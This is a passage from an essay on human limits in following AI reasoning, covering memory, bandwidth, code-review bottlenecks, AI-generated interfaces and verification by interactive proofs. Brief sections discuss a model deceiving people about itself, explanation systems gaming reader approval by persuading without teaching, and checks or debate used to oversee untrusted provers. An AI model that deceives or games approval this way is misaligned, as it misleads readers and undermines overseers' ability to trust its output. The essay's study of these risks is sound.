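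These results are good evidence that reviews help people remember this text. In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, a working note last updated in July 2023, Matuschak rated the evidence as strong that readers who complete the reviews remember reliably, moderate that this takes little time, and emerging that they would otherwise remember much less. He had no evidence yet that the effect extends to other subjects. The retention figures also come from readers who kept up with optional reviews, and other readers might have done worse.

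The figures give a rough estimate of how long a definition takes to learn. Five and a half hours for 112 questions is about three minutes each, including the reading. If each question counts as one definition, ten definitions would take half an hour and 685 would take about 34 hours. The 349,525 definitions needed when nothing repeats would take more than 17,000 hours, or over eight years of full-time work. Better reviews could reduce the three minutes, but only by a constant factor. People do learn new facts more easily in a field they already know, so later definitions might take less time, but data on how well readers remember one chapter can't show how large this effect is.

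Remembering is also only part of understanding. Matuschak found that after a few repetitions he sometimes recognized the wording of a question and gave the answer without thinking. When he faced a real problem, he did not always see which piece of knowledge to use. His essay on reading comprehension is subtitled "Memory failures are often not the root problem."

### Why new representations are rare

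Matuschak and Nielsen give money as one reason computers have not produced more good representations. A new medium is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so companies invest too little. They also think the work is extraordinarily hard. They imagine a designer in ancient Rome whose client wants better numerals for tabulating taxes. The designer could interview mathematicians and watch tax collectors at work, and would probably improve the system, but would be unlikely to arrive at decimal numerals. In decimal notation, a digit's value depends on its position, yet the same fact, 2 + 3 = 5, helps add the units in 72 + 83 and the tens in 27 + 38. Seeing that this would work takes mathematical insight as well as design skill.

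In *Tools for thought*, Matuschak (2021) likewise sees no formula for creating new abstractions. One of his examples is the spreadsheet cell that can calculate its value from other cells but otherwise behaves like any other cell. If inventions like this depend on rare insight, people can't count on a new one every time machines get twice as good.

In *Apps and programming*, a talk at MIT, Matuschak (2026) says that people still invent new interfaces remarkably slowly. Researchers have built software that colors the key sentences of a paper by their role, marks the citations a reader has already read, or collapses sections so that distant passages sit side by side. Each feature usually exists only in its own prototype, so a reader who wants two of them has to switch between programs. In mathematics, by contrast, a new definition can use all the old ones. Matuschak demonstrated a reading environment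 in which several of these features work together, which might let interfaces build on one another in a similar way.

Matuschak also thinks programmers' dominance has held the field back. Inventing an interface takes imagination, deep knowledge of a subject and programming, but only programming can produce working software by itself. AI coding agents are changing this. At the start of 2025, two designers he worked with used agents to make prototypes, which broke down after a couple of revisions. By the end of the year, the designers were developing new interface ideas this way for weeks at a time. Matuschak estimates that he now builds perhaps ten times faster. But he finds that a day of working with agents scatters his attention, and he and both designers have caught themselves going back and forth with an agent to avoid thinking carefully about a problem.

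## The case for a fixed ceiling: attention, bandwidth and working memory

People who expect a fixed ceiling can accept most of the case for better notation. Digits are better than tally marks, and a good definition can save its readers years of work. But these tools change what a person looks at without increasing their mental capacity. Someone who follows a machine's argument through an excellent interface still holds only a handful of things in mind, takes in a little information each second and pursues one line of thought at a time. Psychologists have measured these limits for most of a century, and the limits have not risen as the tools improved.

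### How many things at once

Experimenters often measure memory span by reading out longer and longer lists of unrelated items until the listener can no longer repeat them. The psychologist George Miller estimated the limit at seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan later estimated it at four chunks. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, the number depends on the material. People could recall about eight digits but only about six concrete words. In tests of visual memory, they could remember four or five colors but only one or two shaded cubes.

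Much of the difference between seven and four arises because people use long-term memory to group items. Someone who hears the digits 1, 9, 4, 5 can store them as one item, the year 1945. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* explains that when experimenters keep such help to a minimum, the limit is four items, give or take one. Looking for longer does not seem to raise this limit. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) showed people the same kind of material briefly or for longer and, after allowing for the extra chances to look, estimated the same capacity in both cases.

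Understanding depends on how many items people can relate to each other, as well as how many they can hold in mind. Halford and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* using graphs of interacting factors. A drug, for instance, might help older patients more than younger ones, but only at a high dose and only if they don't smoke. Nobody can understand such a pattern one factor at a time, because the effect of each factor depends on the others. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three factors and four, and with five factors people did no better than guessing.

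This limit is harder to design around than the memory span. A reader can look up a forgotten definition, but looking up five variables doesn't help them see how all five fit together. A better representation would have to replace the five with three that capture the same pattern, and someone has to find those three. That may not be possible for every idea.

### What practice changes

Studies of chess masters give an idea of how much practice can enlarge chunks. Chase and Simon (1973) showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good amateur about 8 and a beginner about 4, though the master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random.

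Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) followed one student who practiced repeating random digits for more than 230 hours over more than a year and a half. His span rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a runner, and he remembered groups of three or four digits as running times, then combined the groups into larger ones. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

An elevenfold improvement is impressive, and it needed no equipment. But at their current pace, machines make a gain of that size in about 13 months, less time than the student spent training. The student's gain was also limited to strings of digits. Doctors and programmers learn far more useful chunks, but they too are beginners outside their field. A machine that reasoned with unfamiliar concepts of its own would leave its readers like the chess master looking at scattered pieces, at least until they learned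 the concepts.

### Ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate how many bits per second people handle in many tasks. They count the outcomes a person could have produced, work out how many doublings from one would reach that number, and divide by the time taken.

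In the memory sport Speed Cards, for example, contestants memorize a shuffled deck and recall it after a delay. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so a champion who memorized one in 12.74 seconds took in about 226 bits, or 17.7 bits per second. Someone typing 120 words per minute produces about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Expert typists rely on this predictability and slow down drastically when typing random characters.

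| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing a long string of zeros and ones | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English narration | 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing an object | 30–50 |

The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore a rough average over tasks that differ up to tenfold. Some of that variation probably comes from how the rates were calculated. People normally understand one another, so speech can't carry three times as much information as listeners receive. The two calculations must therefore treat language as predictable to different degrees. At five bits per word, as in the typing example, the reading figures correspond to about 340 to 540 words per minute, which is fast for a difficult text.

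The exact rate of human thought matters little for keeping pace with machines. Angle, writing for a company that makes brain implants, still puts the bottleneck below 50 bits per second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. If the true rate were 50 instead of 10, the difference would equal about eight months of machine progress. For comparison, the typical American home has a download speed of 262 million bits per second (The New York Times, 2024).

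Attention tightens the limit because people can't run several slow channels in parallel. The eye and ear process many signals at once, but a person with two tasks has to pause before starting the second. At a party, people follow one conversation even though their ears pick up dozens. Zheng and Meister point out that chess grandmasters also consider moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would give them an enormous advantage.

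If thinking itself is the bottleneck, a faster connection to the brain would not remove it. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth link that would let people keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that such a link would carry about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would therefore serve Musk just as well. Nobody has tested this prediction, because existing implants are slower than a healthy person's fingers. One that decodes imagined handwriting produces 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second.

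In their reply, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out processing that people are unaware of, such as the constant adjustments that keep a walker upright. The omission is deliberate, because the rate counts only what changes the outcome of a task.

The reply is a good reason not to describe the whole brain as a 10-bit device, but it matters less for reading a proof, a slow, deliberate task of the kind the estimate covers. It may matter for experts, who often sense that something is wrong with a program before they can say why. That intuition relies on processing the estimate leaves out, but it takes years to train and works best on familiar material.

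A better objection is that bits measure surprise, not importance. Reminding someone who knows group theory of the whole subject takes only a few bits, enough for the word "group". People can therefore still build layers of abstraction under a fixed ceiling on bandwidth, but they have to learn every layer through the same narrow channel. Someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than four gigabytes.

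### Amdahl's law with a person in the loop

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time, so the remaining parts limit how fast the whole program can run. The same arithmetic applies when a person is the slow part.

Suppose a job used to take 100 hours, of which 10 went to a step that only a person can do, such as understanding the result well enough to approve it. The formula from the argument over Engelbart's text editor applies here too. If *h* is the human step's share of the original time, here 0.1, and AI does everything else *s* times faster, the new time is *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of the old one, so

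speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*. With *h* at 10%, no AI can make the job more than ten times faster.

| Human step's share of the original time | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
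| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

In the 100-hour job, an AI that is ten times faster cuts the total to 19 hours, including 10 hours of human work. One that is a hundred times faster cuts it to just under 11 hours, but the human work still takes 10. Any further speedup saves less than an hour. Running many jobs at once doesn't help either, because a person with 100 hours can understand only ten results that take ten hours each.

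### The bottleneck in current work

Mathematicians already notice something like this. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a gain of about 50% in mathematical productivity, although AI often does in a few minutes what would have taken hours. AI helps much less with other steps, such as reorganizing a result to make it clearer. dynomight compares this to flying from London to Rome on a plane that is ten times faster, when the passenger still has to reach the airport and wait to board. By Amdahl's formula, a speed-up of 1.5 from a nearly instant tool would mean that about two-thirds of the original work still takes as long as before. This is one person's impression, but the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) similarly reports that AI became a net benefit to his mathematical understanding only this year, and that the effect is still fairly small.

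The evidence from software is firmer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

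Human reviewers did not speed up enough to keep pace as the number of pull requests tripled. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. These percentages imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. The number with a human comment rose only about 1.7 times, not much more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

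That steady three a month is close to what a fixed ceiling predicts, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews were needed. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. If the main harm is that fewer people understand the code, it may appear only when someone has to change it.

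Public code shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Around 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a human reviewer, and that share hardly changed after coding agents arrived. The median gap between these and pull requests with signs of AI was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for what the paper calls fleet operators, the group with the strongest signs of automation. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, so AI agents can't explain the whole difference.

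Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far the gains from AI reach. They studied more than 100,000 developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The further a measure was from the typing of code, the smaller the gain:

| What developers produced | After adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
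| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, much of it human. How far one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without matching human effort, and at one or above, enough extra code can raise output without limit. They estimate a value of 0.25. With that value, if AI makes the earlier stage's output unlimited while human effort stays the same, the next stage's output rises by at most

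(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

where *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one. If *θ* is 0.9, unlimited code raises the next stage's output only about 2.2 times. Amdahl's law allows tenfold when the human share is 10%, because it lets people move the time they save to the step that holds them up. Real developers do some of this, so the smaller figure is best read as a short-term limit.

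The human bottleneck in this study may be something other than understanding. Developers may lack ideas worth releasing, or put more into each release, and users have limited attention. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either the additional apps were poor or people take time to find good ones, and the data can't show which. The review figures from He and colleagues are more direct evidence on whether people can follow what machines produce.

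Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, expects a different limit. Once AI has solved the problems mathematicians now care about, progress would slow to the rate at which people find new problems that interest them. Machines could pose the problems too, but then people might understand neither the question nor the answer. This is speculation, but it identifies a human step, finding interesting problems, that faster proofs would not remove.

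### Shrinking the human step

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job, but people can change the job. dynomight suspects that automating parts of the old mathematical routine is the wrong way to use AI. If batteries fell to 1% of their present cost, people would redesign the energy system around them. dynomight thinks mathematics could likewise go a lot faster with a human brain still part of the process.

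Computer scientists had this argument in the 1980s, and in 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems. Suppose an AI working at 100 times human speed spends nine hours producing a result, and an engineer then spends one hour understanding it. The project takes 10 hours instead of the 1 + 9 × 100 = 901 hours it would have taken without AI, so the team finishes about 90 times faster. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, because the human step is now about 0.1% of the original time instead of 10%.

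The example works only if one hour is enough to understand 900 hours of work. If the time needed grows in proportion to the work, the human share stays at 10% and the limit on speedup stays the same. Which law applies therefore depends on how quickly that time grows. Where the material repeats, layers of abstraction would make Gustafson's law the better fit, but Amdahl's would better fit a long argument without much structure.

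Some programmers already work on Gustafson's scale for a day at a time. Epoch AI, a research group, used AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to make the changes that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The estimates also don't measure how much of the code the contributors understood.

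The human step can shrink because people understand the work faster or because they understand less of it. At the company He and colleagues studied, it seems to have shrunk mostly because people understood less. The company sent many changes through AI review and, late in the study, automatic approval. That may be a sensible way to produce software, but it increases output without increasing human understanding.

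People can sometimes leave the details to a machine and still control the result. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralyzed person who steers a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words, such as a request for a sip of beer, while the machine predicts the movements. The request takes very few bits, and the person knows at once whether the drink has arrived. Asking for a large program in one sentence also takes very few bits, but the person may not learn for months which of the machine's choices they would have rejected.

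## The case that AI can design representations for us

Until recently, people designed every notation, diagram and interface used for thinking. Few could invent good ones, and their number did not grow as machines got faster. AI-assisted representation design is the use of AI to produce notation, summaries, pictures or interfaces fitted to a human reader. It could make good representations more plentiful, because the AI that designs them would improve along with the AI that does the reasoning.

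### Handing over a task or learning a new operation

Carter and Nielsen (2017) made an early version of this case in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They distinguish two ways a computer can help someone think. One is outsourcing, as when a Go player asks a machine for the best move and gets an answer but is otherwise unchanged. The other is transformation, in which someone learning algebra or an image editor such as Photoshop internalizes new operations and then thinks in terms of them. Carter and Nielsen hoped AI would help people invent new tools for transformation.

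Their main example is a tool for altering typefaces. A picture of a letter that is 64 pixels wide and 64 high takes 4,096 numbers to describe, one for each pixel. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to draw such pictures from only 40 numbers, so every font has a short code, and changing the code changes the font. Making a control for boldness takes four steps:

1. The user picks a few bold fonts and a few ordinary ones.
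2. The program averages the codes of the bold fonts, and separately those of the ordinary fonts.
3. It subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one, which leaves 40 numbers that represent boldness.
4. To make another font bolder, it adds some of that difference to the font's code and draws the result.

Suppose each font's code had two numbers instead of 40, and that ordinary fonts averaged (2, 5) and bold ones (6, 4). The difference is (4, −1). Adding it to a font at (3, 3) gives a bolder font at (7, 2), and adding half of it gives a font at (5, 2.5), for a user who wants half as much boldness. The same steps produce controls for slant, width or any other quality that the user can show by example.

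A simple bolding program thickens every line and soon fills in the hole in a capital A. Carter and Nielsen's tool lowers the crossbar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, which keeps the hole open. Professional designers do the same because it makes the letter easier to read. The tool's network learned this rule from the fonts, without anyone programming it.

The example shows that a machine can find a useful operation and make it available to a person. It is less convincing as a case of transformation, because a person could keep using the slider without noticing the rule about holes. Carter and Nielsen acknowledge that the rule stays implicit in the model, and say a better system would identify such principles and show them to the user. The network also learned mistakes, such as often leaving the tail off the capital Q. In similar models of faces, a control for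 smiling also made people look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. Someone who learned to think with that control might learn the same error.

Carter and Nielsen also imagined a loop in which AI helps people invent new ways of thinking, which then speed up work on AI, though they called this idea extremely speculative. The loop resembles Engelbart's bootstrapping, except that a machine helps make the tools.

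### Models that teach people about themselves

Unlike the typeface tool, a language model can state a rule in words and answer questions about it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using this ability systematically in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. Much interpretability research inspects a model's internal workings. In agentic interpretability, the model helps people build a better understanding of it through a long conversation. It takes the initiative, keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and adapts its explanations.

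Keeping track matters because a system that has no information about the reader must either guess what they need or explain everything. Kim and colleagues imagine a user who must keep repeating that they don't know string theory and want to learn only enough for casual conversation. A good tutor would remember this and choose tasks slightly too hard for the learner to do alone but possible with guidance. Kim and colleagues suggest a model could teach a chess player an unfamiliar strategy this way, by working out where the player's understanding ends and designing puzzles that start there.

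Some research adds new words to a model's vocabulary for concepts that human words don't quite fit, such as the model's own standard for a good answer. Such a word could become a chunk, a unit that people hold in memory as one item. Readers would need chunks like these if machines came to reason with concepts of their own.

This is a proposal with hypothetical examples, and it depends on the model explaining itself well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't explain their own behavior, much as native speakers can't always state the grammar they use. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. This is a serious problem for someone trying to understand the model, but less serious for someone trying to understand its result. A mathematics teacher can explain a theorem well with an argument that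 nobody used to discover it, and students can check each step.

Deception is harder to deal with. Kim and colleagues say that inspecting a model's internals may be better than talking with it when the stakes are high and the model might mislead people. They also suggest combining the two. Researchers would alter parts of the model while it explains what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its false account consistent with what the researchers could see.

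### Interfaces made on request

Generated interfaces have moved from research into ordinary products. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* describes pictures that Claude builds during a conversation and revises as the discussion develops. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), on October 7 GPT-6 gained a feature that chooses between text, pictures and interactive tools to suit the question, and free users began to get it the next day. The Pro reasoning option, which uses GPT-6 Astra and which people turned to for their hardest questions, did not support the feature at launch.

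*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that machines are getting better at this kind of design. It describes a Google system that answers a question by writing a whole web page, usually in a minute or two. When asked for an in-depth explanation of fractals, the system produced a page with sliders for building fractal shapes one step at a time and a calculator for their dimension. Raters preferred its pages to ordinary formatted text 82.8% of the time. When they compared its pages with ones that professional web developers had made for the same questions, they preferred the developers' pages 50% of the time, the system's 35.3% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases.

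Leviathan and colleagues also ran the system with different Gemini models. They rated the results on the scale used for chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means that raters should favor the leader about ten to one:

| Model | Rating | Outputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1,183 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,333 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,624 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,654 | 0% |
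| Gemini 3 | 1,707 | 0% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table implies that raters would choose the newest model's page over the lowest-ranked model's about 95% of the time. As models get better at reasoning, they also seem to get better at designing pages that people like. But the raters did not have to show that they had learned anything about fractals.

### The design loop

A system that designs for understanding would estimate what the reader already knows, propose a representation, test what the reader can do after using it, then revise it and repeat the process. Suppose a programmer has to approve a machine's change to payment software. The system has evidence that she understands databases, so it skips them and draws the path a payment takes. It then asks her what happens if the connection fails halfway through a refund. She answers that the customer gets nothing, but the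 customer actually gets the money twice. The system adds an animation of that case and asks about a similar one.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, built a loop of this kind, but without the reader in it. For each question, an AI model writes a list of weighted criteria, such as clarity and visual structure. The system generates several interfaces, scores them out of 100 and revises the best one, until a version reaches 90 or it has done five rounds. Revision helped considerably. In comparisons with the full system, a version without revision won 17% of the time, and a similar version with revision won 31%. But a model judges how well a page explains quantum physics, for example, and the system doesn't test whether anyone learns from it.

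The loop has plenty of room to improve. A machine could try five thousand forms where a human designer might try five, and more as computing gets cheaper. It can also fit each form to one person, whereas a textbook writer has to aim at an average student. And it could learn from a great many readers. OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 140 million people a week use ChatGPT to understand math and science concepts.

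The reader's available time and learning speed do not grow. At roughly three minutes per definition, an estimate from Quantum Country, a result that rests on 200 ideas takes 10 hours to learn. If the reader already knows 150 of them and the system can identify which, the remaining 50 take two and a half hours. If the system then finds a form of the result that needs only 20 new ideas, the reader can finish in one hour. This is a tenfold gain, but if the number of new ideas grows in proportion to the length of the machine's work, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, then after a year the reader will again need 10 hours.

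Better design could keep people in step with machine reasoning only if it kept finding representations in which the number of new ideas grew much more slowly than the reasoning itself. That is possible only when the reasoning contains repeated patterns. AI could help a lot where human designers have missed those patterns. But if a machine's argument depends on 200 separate ideas that the reader doesn't know, no representation can reduce them to 20 without leaving something out.

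### When the reward is the reader's approval

The main objection to the loop is that a system rewarded for making readers feel that they understand may learn to produce that feeling whether or not they do, and the easiest way to produce it may be persuasion. Much current work on generated interfaces uses preference as its measure. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) predicts which of two screens a particular user would choose, and *AlignUI* (2026) uses a dataset of people's preferences to guide the design. Preference is a reasonable measure for a hotel booking form, because users soon find out whether the form works, but someone reading a difficult argument may never find out that they misunderstood it.

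Chen and colleagues found signs of the problem in their own results. Of the people who commented on how credible or professional an answer seemed, 86.5% preferred the generated interface to a chat. Some said it gave sounder advice, although many acknowledged that both answers were reasonable. Only about 3% of comments concerned credibility, so the exact figure means little. But Chen and colleagues also warn that a polished presentation may make users overconfident in wrong information. The general preference for generated interfaces varied by subject, at 93.8% for data analysis but only 50% for advanced AI and machine learning, where much of the material is mathematical. A later section covers experiments on whether AI explanations improve people's judgment.

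A designer who relies on approval can also reject a good representation. Carter and Nielsen describe a 1948 workshop at which the physicists Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman presented their versions of the same theory. Schwinger won immediate acclaim using conventional algebra, while Feynman mystified the audience with what are now called Feynman diagrams. A system that learned from the audience's reaction would have dropped the diagrams, although physicists later found that they were mathematically equivalent to Schwinger's version and more powerful.

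The more explanations an AI searches through, the more the choice of reward matters. Suppose explanations differ in how much they teach and how convincing they feel, that these two qualities are unrelated, and that readers' approval is the sum of both. Suppose also that convincingness varies three times as much as teaching does. If both qualities follow a bell curve, the explanation that teaches best out of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average at teaching, where a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. The explanation with the highest approval will be only about 1.0 above average at teaching, but 3.1 above average at convincing people. Choosing by approval therefore gives readers about a third of the available improvement in teaching, though they feel as if they got nearly all of it.

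The result is worse if the two qualities conflict. Leaving out the hardest step of an argument can make it more convincing but less informative. In this example, if the correlation between the qualities is below −1/3, choosing by approval gives readers an explanation that teaches less than average, and searching longer gives them one that teaches even less.

### A test that confidence cannot pass

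Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether people can predict a model's behavior in new cases. For example, a user reads a model-generated explanation that the model rates flowery language highly, then predicts which new answers it will rate highly. The score is how often the user's predictions match the model's actual ratings, regardless of how certain the user feels.

A reader who needs to understand a result, rather than the model's habits, should face a broader test:

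- The reader applies the result to a case that the explanation did not mention, or works out what would change without one of its assumptions.
- Half of the results are wrong, and the system explains them as if they were right. A reader who accepts everything scores only 50%.
- The reader answers with the interface closed, and again some days later.
- People who had no part in designing the interface write the questions, and the system never sees them in advance.
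- Similar readers spend the same amount of time with an ordinary written explanation.

Scoring can also penalize false confidence. Readers could state the probability that their answer is right, then lose the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A reader who claims to be 90% sure but is right 60% of the time would lose an average of 0.33 per question, more than the 0.25 lost by someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions and says 50%. An interface that made readers surer without making them more accurate would therefore lower their score.

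Parts of this test already exist. Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*, asked 60 American students aged 15 to 18 to study a textbook chapter on the adolescent brain. Some read it as a digital textbook, while others used a Google system that turned it into simplified text, slides, narrated video, an audio lesson and a map of the ideas. Education experts wrote one test for the students to take immediately and another for three days later. Two people separately scored a third of the written answers without knowing which version each student had used. Students who used the AI system learned more and had a better experience.

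This is better evidence than a preference rating, but the AI version also included quizzes and feedback. Practice questions help people remember ordinary text too, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the new representations from that of the practice. Heldreth and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which AI-personalized vocabulary exercises made students more motivated but didn't help them learn more, so measuring motivation alone would have been misleading.

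The greatest practical difficulty is finding enough readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation, an experiment needs about 250 people in each group. A popular service can easily find that many people learning fractions, but perhaps only a few dozen people can follow a result at the edge of a field. Good aids, such as those built for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI helped produce in November 2026, matter most for these readers. Each of them can also learn a result for the first time only once, so the system can't fairly compare two representations of it on the same person. It has to learn from how that person handled other material, or from how other people handled this result.

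Kim and colleagues suggest using language models to stand in for human readers during development, while keeping real people as the final test. This would make trials fast and cheap, but an AI reader that can hold a whole proof in memory is bad at predicting where a person will get lost. A useful simulated reader would need human limits, such as a working memory of about four unfamiliar chunks, and researchers would have to compare its mistakes with those of real readers.

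## The case that checking can replace understanding

Even the best explanation takes time to learn from. Some people argue that humans don't need to follow machine reasoning at all if they can check the results with little effort. The argument is strongest when checking takes less effort than the original work and that effort grows more slowly as the work gets larger, because a slow checker could then keep up with much faster machines.

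### Freivalds' test

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is a clear example. Each entry in the product of two matrices *A* and *B* combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*. If both are 1,000 by 1,000, the schoolbook method takes about 2,000 steps for each of a million entries, or about two billion in all.

Suppose a machine returns a matrix *C* and claims that it is the product. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this without multiplying *A* by *B*:

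1. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write down the results as a list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two answers differ.

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the machine gives the last number as 51. If *r* is (1, 1), step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the check catches the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because *r* multiplies the column containing it by zero.

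Each check catches a wrong answer at least half the time, however large the matrices are. Take any wrong entry. With the other coin tosses fixed, the two answers can agree in that entry's row for at most one of the two values of its column's toss. Twenty independent checks therefore miss an error at most once in 2²⁰ times, less than once in a million. This holds even if a machine chose the error to evade the checks, as long as it could not predict the coin tosses.

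Multiplying a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix by a list of 1,000 numbers takes about two million steps. One check uses three of these multiplications, or about six million steps, so twenty checks take about 120 million.

| Size of matrices | Steps to multiply | Steps for 20 checks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 by 1,000 | 2 billion | 120 million | 17 times |
| 10,000 by 10,000 | 2 trillion | 12 billion | 167 times |
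| 100,000 by 100,000 | 2 quadrillion | 1.2 trillion | 1,667 times |

For matrices smaller than about 60 by 60, redoing the multiplication is quicker than running the test. Above that size, the speedup from the test grows in proportion to the width of the matrices. The person who runs the test learns that *C* is right but not what its numbers mean.

### A weak checker and a strong prover

Ordinary spot checks are much less powerful than Freivalds' test. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organizer who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, the organizer has to check 95 to have a 95% chance of finding it. In Freivalds' test, each check mixes many entries together, so a single error shows up in at least half of the possible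 checks.

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Suppose someone who can't tell red from green holds two balls, and a friend claims that they are different colors. The first person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they switched places. A friend who sees no difference can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the first person can be almost certain that the colors differ without seeing the difference.

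By the early 1990s, computer scientists had proved that this kind of questioning works for an enormous range of problems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarizes the two main results. The first is that a fast verifier can check any computation that uses a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long. An example is working out whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. The method turns claims into polynomials, formulas such as *x*³ + 2*x*. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 10 can agree at ten values of *x* at most, so if the verifier picks one of a billion values at random, a false polynomial will almost certainly give the wrong answer.

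The other result concerns probabilistically checkable proofs, in which the prover rewrites a proof in a longer form that spreads any error throughout the text. The verifier reads three bits, chosen at random, and has a real chance of catching a false proof. Repeating the check raises that chance as high as the verifier likes, and the number of bits needed does not grow with the length of the proof.

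In 1991, Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy wrote that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers" (quoted in *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*). In *Delegating Computation* (2017), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum made the idea more practical with proofs that an ordinary server can produce. A client can check these proofs in time nearly proportional to the size of the input, instead of rerunning the whole computation.

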